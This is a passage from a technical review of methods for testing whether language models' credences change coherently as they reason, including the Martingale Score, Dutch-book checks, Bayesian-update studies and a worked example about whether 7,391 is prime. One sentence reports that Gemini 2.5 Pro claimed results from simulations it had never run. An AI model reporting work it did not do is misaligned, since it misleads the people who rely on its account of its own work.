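The property follows from conditionalization. Suppose a reasoner is about to take a step that will have exactly one of the results $E_1, \dots, E_k$, and that she will conditionalize on whichever one occurs. By her present credences, her expected later credence in $H$ is

$$\sum_i Cr(E_i)\,Cr(H \mid E_i) = \sum_i Cr(H \cap E_i) = Cr(H)$$

The first equality is the definition of conditional credence, and the second holds because exactly one of the results must occur. The results need not be observations. A result can be the outcome of a long division, if the reasoner is allowed to be uncertain of it, as she is under Hacking's standard. A logically omniscient reasoner has the property trivially, because her credence never changes.

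The earlier figures for 7,391 follow this rule. The starting credence of 0.11 is 1/ln(7,391), since about one in $\ln n$ numbers near $n$ is prime. A prime larger than $p$ always survives division by $p$, whereas only a share $(p-1)/p$ of all the remaining numbers do. By Bayes' theorem, each failed division by $p$ therefore multiplies her credence by $p/(p-1)$:

| Last failed divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 |
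|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in "prime" | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

She now has 19 to try. If it fails, her credence will rise to 0.656, and if it divides the number, her credence will drop to 0. Her expected credence is

$$\frac{18}{19}(0.656) + \frac{1}{19}(0) = 0.62$$

which is where she already stands. Seven rises in a row followed by a collapse are therefore perfectly coherent. At each step a rise was the more likely or equally likely result, and before the last division she could have given odds of 18 to 1 on another one. But that rise would have been worth only 0.035, and the unlikely fall cost her 0.62. People often summarize the martingale property by saying that nobody can predict the direction of a coherent reasoner's next change, which is true only of the average change.

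The multiplication rule assumes that divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another, so that one in $p$ of the remaining numbers is divisible by $p$. This is very nearly right for small primes but fails towards the end of the search. Applied to every prime up to 83, the rule gives a credence of only 0.91, although a number divisible by none of them must be prime. A reasoner who trusted the rule that far could foresee a jump in credence at the end, and would need better estimates for the larger primes.

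The evaluator also has to average the model's changes in credence over many questions of the kind the model expects. If she tests it only on composite numbers, a good reasoner's credence in "prime" will fall to 0 every time. She can predict that change because she selected the numbers, but the reasoner can't. Running one question many times creates the same problem. Nearly all good traces about 7,391 end in "no", but the model has no way to predict this before it divides by 19.

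The test must also use a proposition fixed in advance. After the failed division by 17, the reasoner's leading answer is "prime", at 0.62. Once she completes the search, she will be certain of whichever answer then leads, so her confidence in her leading answer will rise by 0.38. The expected change in her credence in "prime", however, is zero. The probability of the leading option, which Scalena and colleagues tracked, should therefore rise in any good trace, so this rise is not evidence of bias.

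### A measure that passes automatically

One way of measuring belief cannot fail this test. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that the resampling forecast has the martingale property however badly the model reasons. If $c$ is the next piece of text, then

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q, c_{1:k})\; p_{k+1}(a)$$

where $p_{k+1}$ depends on $c$. The forecast already averages over everything the model might write next. If the model tends to talk itself out of correct answers, the forecast has included that tendency from the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, use the same fact to train reasoning models. They estimate the chance of a correct final answer from each point in a tree of partial traces, and spend most of their extra samples where that chance is far from both 0 and 1. This is useful for training, but the same property makes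 resampling useless for detecting a predictable change of belief.

Zhou and colleagues track the probability that a model would answer correctly if stopped now, which drifts upward whenever further reasoning is expected to help. They caution that zero drift is not the same as calibration and is not required for rationality, since a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout has zero drift. Because the probability of being correct, like the confidence of the leading answer, should rise during useful reasoning, the evaluator needs a different quantity for the martingale test, the forced-answer probability of a fixed claim, such as $F_k(\text{prime})$.

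She also has to follow the same traces from beginning to end. Zhou and colleagues forced a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the traces that kept going improved by 20 points in total. The average fell because the traces that finished and dropped out of it were mostly on problems the model got right. A study of credences that averaged over unfinished traces could find a drift for the same reason.

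### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test for language models. They regress the change of credence on the credence at the start:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the score. If the expected change is zero at every starting credence, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains, on average, 0.06 more than a claim that starts at 0.2. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment, a tendency for reasoning to push credence further in the direction it already leaned.

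The slope reveals only some violations. A model that raised every credence by 0.1 would have a slope of zero, even though its changes were predictable. This violation would appear in the intercept, $\beta_0$, which should also be zero.

The experiments tested six models on questions in three domains: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket and concerned events after the models' training. The second domain was contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose members invite counterarguments. In the third, the model acted as area chair for a machine learning conference and accepted or rejected a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

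Each model reasoned either by chain of thought or by debating a copy of itself. The prompt either gave no special instruction, told the model to be critical of its prior opinion, or told it to argue only for its existing belief. A separate model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. Each slope covers a single reasoning step, so the effect can accumulate. A slope of 0.1 that pushed credences away from 0.5 for five steps would multiply their distance from 0.5 by 1.6, moving a credence of 0.6 to 0.66. Debate did better in forecasting, with 12 of its 18 slopes negative and none significantly different from zero.

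Asking the models to be critical hardly helped. The average slope was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with none. The prompt to argue one side raised the average only to 0.082, surprisingly little given that it practically orders the model to entrench. In forecasting, this prompt had a clear effect, raising GPT-4o's slope from 0.002 to 0.090. But all three negative chain-of-thought slopes came from using it in paper review. Either some models responded by moving away from their first leaning, or the score was measuring something else there.

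He and colleagues then compared the score with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. In forecasting by chain of thought, setups with a slope near zero tended to have Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while a slope of 0.04 was associated with scores above it. The association remained in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt.

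He and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call this link causal. They changed entrenchment through prompts, and a prompt that forbids any mention of the opposite view can harm a forecast in other ways. They also report finding no such link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as an answer key. ChangeMyView, where the slopes were largest, has no answer key.

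### Whose prior it was

The starting credence in these experiments is the judge's, because He et al. instructed GPT-4o to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including an initial belief before the first step. They therefore regress GPT-4o's change of mind as it reads someone else's argument. That argument is new evidence to a reader, so the setting differs from a model working something out for itself. If the judge and the model share a first impression, a one-sided trace will push the judge further in the direction it already leaned, regardless of how the model's own credence changed.

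The judge's instructions create another difficulty. The judge received all the steps at once and filled in a credence beside each, so information about how a trace ended could leak into its initial credence. Suppose the initial credence should be 0.5 on two questions, but the judge writes 0.55 for one because that trace will bring it to 0.8, and 0.45 for the other because that trace will bring it to 0.2. The changes are then +0.25 and −0.25, and the slope is 5. A leak a fraction of that size would be enough to produce slopes like those He and colleagues report.

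It is unknown whether later steps influenced the judge's first numbers. He et al. compared the judge, GPT-4o, with three other models and two people, whose credences correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. That is respectable agreement, but the people did the task the same way and could have made the same mistake. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove that risk. Forcing the reasoning model to answer partway through would also get closer to its own credence.

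### When good reasoning has a positive slope

Even with perfect measurement, a positive slope doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrational. The derivation uses an expectation based on the reasoner's own credences, while the regression averages over what actually happened. The two agree only if the starting credences were calibrated, so that, for example, claims held at 0.7 were true 70% of the time.

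Suppose instead that a model is underconfident when it has to answer at once. Claims it holds at 0.7 are true 80% of the time, and claims it holds at 0.3 are true 20% of the time. Its reasoning is flawless, so every credence ends at 1 or 0, correctly. The claims that started at 0.7 end at 0.8 on average, a rise of 0.1, and those that started at 0.3 end at 0.2, a fall of 0.1. The slope is

$$\frac{0.1 - (-0.1)}{0.7 - 0.3} = +0.5$$

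That is about five times the ChangeMyView average, even though the reasoning has no flaws. An overconfident first guess has the opposite effect. If 80% of the claims the model first rates at 0.9 are true, and 20% of those it first rates at 0.1 are true, flawless reasoning gives a slope of −0.25, and the model appears to overcorrect.

An underconfident first guess is still a kind of fault. Anyone with a record of the model's past answers could raise its 0.7 estimates to 0.8 without further reasoning, so a trader in a logical inductor's market would exploit this easily computed pattern. But the pattern appears only across many questions, so no check within a single trace would have revealed it. The fault was also in the model's initial confidence, which the trace then corrected.

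Bad reasoning can also have a slope of zero. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple model of "hypothesis lock-in", in which a language model draws a first hypothesis and then writes a trace conditioned on it, so the trace seldom contradicts it. In an extreme case, a model with credence 0.7 in a claim draws "true" in 70% of runs and "false" in 30%, and ends each run certain of whichever it drew. Its average final credence in the claim is still 0.7, so it passes the test even though its reasoning is pure rationalization.

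If the same model always argued for its leading answer, 0.7 would become 1, 0.3 would become 0, and the slope would be 1.5. The entrenchment measured in a rationalizing model can therefore depend on how much randomness the evaluator allows in sampling. He and colleagues allowed very little for most models, which would tend to expose this kind of rationalization.

The following reasoners all start at 0.7 on half of the claims and 0.3 on the other half:

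| Reasoner | Slope | Final credence in its answer | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated start, flawless reasoning | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Underconfident start, flawless reasoning | +0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Calibrated start, then moves to 0.8 or 0.2 whatever the truth | +0.5 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Calibrated start, then argues for a randomly drawn answer | 0 | 1 | 58% |

The slope pairs each good reasoner with a bad one. The last two columns separate them.

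### Noise, and a later use of the score

Errors in measuring the starting credence push the slope the other way. If a reading happens to come out too high, the next one will probably be lower, and the regression will record a fall from a high credence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the size of the effect. For a coherent reasoner whose true credences have variance $V$, and whose readings have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the slope tends to

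$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}$$

If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this equals −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. An evaluator who estimates each credence from a few sampled answers can easily have errors that large.

They checked the formula on a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings. Its measured slope was −0.035, when it should have been zero. Their remedy uses the reading before the starting one, whose error has no connection with the errors in the change:

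$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

This brought the simulated agent's slope to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction requires at least three readings per trace and errors that are independent between readings. Independent noise cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it would have made them too small. The correction does not remove the error that comes from the judge seeing some of the ending, because that error makes the starting credence correlate with the change.

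Only one of the six models in the 2025 experiments, DeepSeek R1, was trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning. It was the least entrenched, although all nine of its chain-of-thought slopes were significantly positive, averaging about 0.05. He and colleagues say they did not study models trained this way systematically. Akke and colleagues later applied the corrected score to five newer reasoning models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a batch of chemical or biological experiments and saw the results. A judge read each trace and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient or condition was to belong to the best combination.

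The slopes were negative at every round, with or without chemical names in the prompt. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data and do not entrench. They found the same with a second test, which compares how far credences move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a coherent credence $c$ in a yes-or-no question and its next value $c'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c' - c)^2\big] = c(1-c) - \mathbb{E}\big[c'(1-c')\big]$$

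When the reasoner tries dividing 7,391 by 19, the expected movement in its credence and the expected drop in its uncertainty are both 0.021. Because both quantities can be summed over all the readings in a trace, the test detects a model that swings back and forth and finishes where it began, which a comparison of first and last credences would miss. The models' beliefs moved more than the drop in uncertainty warranted.

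These results don't contradict the earlier ones. The models in the later experiments received real measurements between readings, so the score mostly measures how they handled evidence rather than deduction. The calibration problem also remains, because the correction was tested on an agent whose starting credences were calibrated by construction. A model with overconfident first opinions about chemistry would have a negative slope even if it weighed the data perfectly. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones, as expected if the first opinions were too strong. But the slopes stayed negative afterwards, so initial overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

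### Data that separate the cases

An answer key resolves most of the ambiguity. With one, an evaluator can check whether the starting and final credences are calibrated, and compare Brier scores before and after the reasoning. For the underconfident reasoner in the table, the score improves from 0.17 to 0. For the reasoner that moves to 0.8 or 0.2 regardless of the truth, it worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. He et al. report that, on average, the judged credences moved slightly closer to the truth over the course of the reasoning. So at least some of the predictable movement may have been overdue correction, especially in forecasting.

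Splitting traces by whether the final answer was right can also help, if done carefully. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports forced answers from the model Qwen3-VL-8B on mathematics problems with pictures. The probability of the model's final answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The rise alone proves nothing, because the researchers chose which answer to track by looking at where the trace ended. But if reasoning helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, we would expect wrong answers to gain less. The similar curves fit entrenchment better than underconfidence. However, they show only the gain, so wrong answers might still have started and ended lower.

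An evaluator without an answer key can test the model by shifting its leaning at random. Because a random shift is unrelated to the truth, a sound reasoner's final credence should not depend on it. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. At 90 points where the model had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a remark that it had made an error and that the answer should be some wrong value. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the wrong value 64% of the time and the correct one 32%. When allowed to continue, it finished with the correct answer in 94% of runs, almost exactly as often as without the remark.

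The model discarded the planted leaning, which an entrenched model would have kept to the end. But it did so on problems where it could recompute the answer. He and colleagues looked for entrenchment on questions where a model can't do that, such as questions about next year's election.

### Drift over repeated answers

Predictable drift also occurs when a model does no reasoning at all. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer one multiple-choice question up to 100 times in a single list. They told the models to draw each answer independently, according to how probable the model thought each option was. A model's earlier answers therefore give it no evidence about the question, so the average probability of each option should be the same on every line. Because the model does no work between answers, an evaluator can fairly average over many runs of one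 question.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation, and suggest that a model's own answers gradually give it a summary of how uncertain it is. But the settled belief was less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the most frequent answer in these lists was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model was asked once.

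They propose two remedies. The first is to ask the question several times separately and put those answers at the start of the list. This reduced the drift, and using five such answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The second is to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions match the average of its later ones, treating the later ones as a fixed target. This reduced the drift further, and the two remedies worked best together.

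Removing the drift did not reliably improve calibration. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 for a single ordinary answer to 0.067 after fine-tuning with five starting answers. On school science questions, fine-tuning with one starting answer raised the gap from 0.125 to 0.194. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

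They tried one extension to reasoning, in which OLMo-3.1-32B wrote a series of complete solutions to mathematics and science problems. Its internal representations of the solutions varied at first and then became more alike. This shows that the solutions grew more similar, but it doesn't show whether credence drifts within any one of them. The fine-tuning remedy would also have a different effect on reasoning. Training a model to state at once what it would conclude after eight divisions means training it to factor numbers without writing out the steps, which it may be unable to do.

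He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score itself as a training objective. But a model can reach a score of zero by never changing its credence, like the constant wrong answer that Zhou and colleagues describe. More generally, Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, thinks penalties for incoherence should complement other training signals, because a perfectly coherent model can still have a terrible prior. A model that had merely stopped updating would fail the check that He and colleagues would want, which is for the Brier score to fall along with the Martingale Score.

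## Testing whether related beliefs move together

The martingale test checks a model's credence in one claim at a time, but a discovery usually affects many claims. A model that finds 7,391 = 19 × 389 should stop believing that 7,391 is prime, and should also accept that the fraction 19/7,391 simplifies and that the number's smallest divisor above 1 is not 23. If the model changes only its answer to the original question, it has hardly learned the factorization. The probability axioms determine which combinations of credences in these related claims are consistent.

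### Credences that fail to add up

The simplest check compares a claim with its negation. If a model gives "7,391 is prime" a credence of 0.62 and "7,391 is not prime" a credence of 0.45, the two sum to 1.07 instead of 1.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) applies this check to seven older models, including GPT-4o, using up to 400 uncertain claims about history, science and similar subjects. On average, 86% of the pairs failed the check by more than five percentage points. Telling the models to think step by step left the figure at 86%, but none of them was trained for reasoning.

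*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two newer systems on 480 such pairs: Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. Jev's pairs missed by 0.064 on average. Qwen's missed by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of its first word, "yes" or "no", but by only 0.122 when they asked it to state a probability. By the first-word measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

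The law of total probability connects more answers:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example in which several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless, and the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that accepts all those figures but answers 0.40 when asked directly about the plant contradicts itself. Potash measures such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so the gap between 0.307 and 0.40 is 0.41.

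Potash asked seven 2026 models each question in a separate call. The average gap ranged from 0.08 (1.5 percentage points) for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Every model did well on the synthetic problems that stated all the probabilities. The gaps were largest for claims with several parts when the prompt described the evidence only in words.

Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two estimates of the same quantity can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. A large gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The figure computed from a model's own component answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39 to 49% of cases.

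The length of the reasoning had no visible effect on coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent models, wrote about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while three less coherent models wrote 4,400 to 7,200. When Potash asked one question in three wordings, the gap was no larger or smaller for the wording that drew the longest trace. But neither comparison included answers given without reasoning. Each answer also had its own trace, so a deduction in one trace could not affect the other answers.

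Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check all the relations within a set of claims at once by looking for a Dutch book. In one case, a model gave probability 0.4000 to one range for a stock's return, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor can buy a ticket on each range, each paying $1 if the return falls in it, for $0.7833 in total, and sell a $1 ticket on the combined range for $0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 3.3 cents, or 1.1 cents per $1 ticket.

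To find the best such bet, let $p_i$ be the stated probability of claim $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the claim is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses stakes $b_i$, with a negative stake for a ticket he sells, and his guaranteed profit is

$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

This profit is also the smallest correction that would make the credences coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 removes the contradiction. (It is one way of measuring degrees of incoherence.)

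Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions about the next day's return for each of 100 stock-date pairs, using a new session for every question. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the profit.

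### Irrationality or a fault of the measurement

Random variation explains some of these failures. Potash used the three wordings to separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini.

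In other models, noise explains very little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging the answers hardly reduced the profit that Andrews and Sarkar could extract. Jev's errors were about five times what its own variation would produce. The two figures for Qwen show that the choice of measure can matter more than noise.

Asking related questions in separate conversations can also make a model's answers incoherent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models 30 sets of related questions about future events. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of violation. When the questions shared a chat, only 10% of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set did for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-OSS-120B also became almost perfectly coherent when it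 answered all 14 stock questions together.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a consistent set of beliefs across chats. That seems right, but it also means that coherence within a chat is not much of an achievement, because a model whose earlier answer of 0.7 is in the chat only has to subtract to give the negation 0.3.

Even a perfect predictor of text may give different answers in different contexts. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a body of text in which half the writers assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose that 80% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 20% of those who deny it. The best predictor will then give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one, and a bettor can profit by buying a bet on the claim at the lower price and selling it at the higher one.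 Both figures are correct predictions of what the writer will say. Dragonevskiy grants that using such clues is not irrational in itself. But when a user happens to phrase a question formally, the phrasing is no longer evidence about the claim.

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned an irrelevant detail, that their phone battery was at 70%. This would be hard to defend as a reasonable response to evidence.

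Incoherence between a model's answers to separate prompts is a real fault if people use the model as a source of probabilities, because they will get contradictory advice. But it doesn't show that the answers aren't beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

Incoherence between sessions is also weak evidence against any particular trace. A reasoner is at fault for incoherence that an easy check would have revealed, but a model in one session can't check its answers in another. A model that gives contradictory answers from the same trace is at fault, because it could have compared them.

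### Moving on new evidence

Bayes' rule determines how far a credence should move when evidence arrives. In the earlier example, a search reported a factor for 90% of composite numbers and 5% of primes, so such a report should raise a model's credence that 7,391 is composite from 0.4 to 0.92. It multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18. In logarithms, the rule is

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} - \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

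A model that moves only to 0.70 has changed its log-odds by 1.25, which is in the right direction but just 43% of the 2.89 that the evidence warrants.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the two sides of this equation in 6,460 cases. For example, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability that a text would name Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author. They compared this with how much more probable the sentence was after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's.

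The models came from five families, had at most about 15 billion parameters, and had been trained only to predict text. The correlation between the expected and observed changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Across all the models, it rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But the correlation doesn't measure whether the changes were large enough. A model whose changes were always a third of the expected size would have a perfect correlation. Every model changed too little, and the largest Qwen model's changes were about 48% of the expected size. Imran and colleagues suspect that this shortfall is partly due to their evidence sentences, which were much less probable as text than the names.

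A study of newer models found a similar regularity but a different size of change. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, elicited probabilities for the candidate answers to 4,975 problems, mainly from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They then gave each model outside evidence, such as a verifier's scores or retrieved material, and elicited the probabilities again. With $q$ for the old probabilities, $b$ for the strength of the evidence and $\tilde q$ for the new probabilities, they fitted

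$$\log \tilde q(i) = \alpha\,\big(\log q(i) + \log b(i)\big) + c$$

If $b$ is the true likelihood, Bayes' rule requires $\alpha = 1$. The researchers found $\alpha = 1.163$, which would turn combined odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 5 to 1. The equation explained 76% of the variation. An $\alpha$ above 1 doesn't prove that the models overreacted, because the researchers constructed $b$ themselves, and $\alpha$ changed when they rescaled it. However, settings with a higher $\alpha$ generally had worse calibration.

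Filbry and colleagues tested models on longer sequences of evidence in two games. In Twenty Questions, they compared a model's beliefs about a hidden animal with the beliefs they calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. In ProteinWorld, a game they designed, the model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from experimental results, and the prompt supplied every probability it needed.

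Without reasoning, five models soon departed from Bayes' rule in both games, and by the end they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian player did. In both games, reasoning improved all three models that supported it. These models then computed the correct probabilities almost exactly in the simple version of ProteinWorld. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal player once it could run code.

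### When the only news is a deduction

In the experiments on Bayes' rule, the models received outside evidence, such as a sentence about someone's taste in books, a verifier's score or a laboratory result, whereas a reasoning trace supplies only deductions. These experiments show whether a model gives evidence the right weight, but a model could do that and still fail to update its other beliefs to fit a deduction.

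In the simple version of ProteinWorld, as in a reasoning trace, the model gets no new evidence while it reasons. The prompt already contains the experimental results and all the relevant probabilities, so the correct answer can be calculated. Turning on reasoning still improves the models' answers from poor to nearly exact. But Filbry and colleagues compared separate runs with and without reasoning, and they asked for credences only in a single list of alternatives. They did not test whether reaching a conclusion in a trace also changed the model's credences in that conclusion's consequences.

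To test whether related beliefs move together, an evaluator would choose a question and several linked claims, including the negation of the answer, a consequence and some alternatives. She would then cut a single reasoning trace at several points. At each cut, she would make the model answer about each claim separately, using a fresh copy of the text so far, so that its answer about one claim could not affect its answer about another. She would then check whether the model's credences had changed as the deductions up to each cut required.

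For 7,391, a reasoner who began with only the number's approximate size and then learned the results of the divisions would have these credences:

| Claim | Before the trace | After 2 to 17 fail | After 19 × 389 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,391 is prime | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 7,391 is not prime | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 19 divides 7,391 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The fraction 19/7,391 simplifies | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
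| 7,391 is composite, with no divisor from 2 to 19 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0 |

A model can start from different probabilities, but the relations between the rows should hold. The first two rows must always sum to 1. The third and fourth must be equal, because 19 is prime. After the failed division by 17, the first, third and fifth rows must also sum to 1, since they cover every remaining possibility.

The credence that 19 divides the number should stay the same in the second column, because the earlier divisions provide almost no evidence about 19. A model that became more confident of everything as it wrote would fail this test. The evaluator could also include an unrelated claim, such as a forecast of rain in Lisbon, and check that the model's credence in it does not change.

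Andrews and Sarkar's formula could turn each column into a score if the evaluator listed only the outcomes that the trace had not yet ruled out. This would apply Hacking's standard, because the bettor could not exploit a fact that the model had not yet worked out. Once the trace reaches "19 × 389", only one outcome remains. If the model then gave "7,391 is prime" a credence of 0.02 but "19/7,391 simplifies" only 0.60, the bettor could guarantee a gain of 40 cents per dollar. Before blaming the model, the evaluator should tell it that 19 divides 7,391 and check that it can infer that the fraction simplifies.

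Comparing credences before and after the trace also helps separate measurement errors from the trace's effects. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.07 at every cut, the trace did not cause the excess. The evaluator would still need to test several wordings of each claim to distinguish a real change from noise.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design in *Same Answer, Different Future*, testing whether a model's estimate is consistent with how readily it revises that estimate. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias should give heads a probability of 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. But one more head should raise the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, because the second rests on more evidence.

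Researchers gave nine open models a record of 64 tosses, written out in full or summarized as a count of heads and tails. They added 16 new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the old record. The correct number is 64 for both forms. When the models answered without reasoning, they gave the written-out record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote the counts into their traces and gave the old record the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

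Counting tosses already in the prompt is pure deduction, and it corrected how far the estimate moved in response to new evidence. This is good evidence that a written deduction can affect more than a single answer. But the model counted the old and new tosses together in its traces, so the experiment does not compare the same set of beliefs before and after a trace.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it is a useful predictor for highly capable models, and they propose ways to study how such a belief changes during reasoning. If a single degree of belief predicted a model's answers to related questions equally well before and after a reasoning trace, those answers must have moved together.

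Beliefs can also move together in the wrong direction. When a model in the coin experiment miscounted the tosses, its estimate followed the wrong count. Likewise, the model that wrote 10,733 = 3 × 3,577 could pass every test in the table. To expose the mistake, the evaluator would have to include a claim about the multiplication itself, such as "3 × 3,577 ends in 3".

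## Testing whether the model counts its own words as evidence

A model's credences can be fully consistent with each other and still be overconfident. Suppose a model writes "so 7,391 is probably prime" after a few failed divisions, repeats it in a summary, and repeats it again before answering. If its confidence rises each time, it has counted the failed divisions three times. Language models are vulnerable to this mistake because they process their own earlier text the same way they process a user's.

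A model can legitimately condition on its own text when the text records work it can rely on. In the earlier example, finding a factorization that passed a check raised the model's credence that 7,391 is composite from 0.4 to 0.92. Writing "19 × 389" a second time should leave it at 0.92. Finding a factorization that passes the check in a second search, with the same success rates and errors independent of the first, would raise it to 0.995.

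### What a second trace is worth

Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in a claim $A$, and its traces conclude $A$ with probability 0.8 if $A$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. A trace that concludes $A$ then doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.4} = 3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 are a credence of 0.75. The model now writes more traces, which also conclude $A$. What they are worth depends on where their errors come from:

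| Traces that conclude $A$ | Credence if later traces repeat the first one's errors | Credence if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

A model that treats copies as independent traces ends up with a credence of 0.92 in $A$ when it should have 0.75. A copy's agreement adds no evidence because the copy could not have disagreed, whereas an independent second trace could have concluded "not $A$" and brought the credence back down to 0.50. If the second trace has a 50% chance of being a copy and is otherwise independent, two agreeing traces warrant a credence of 0.79.

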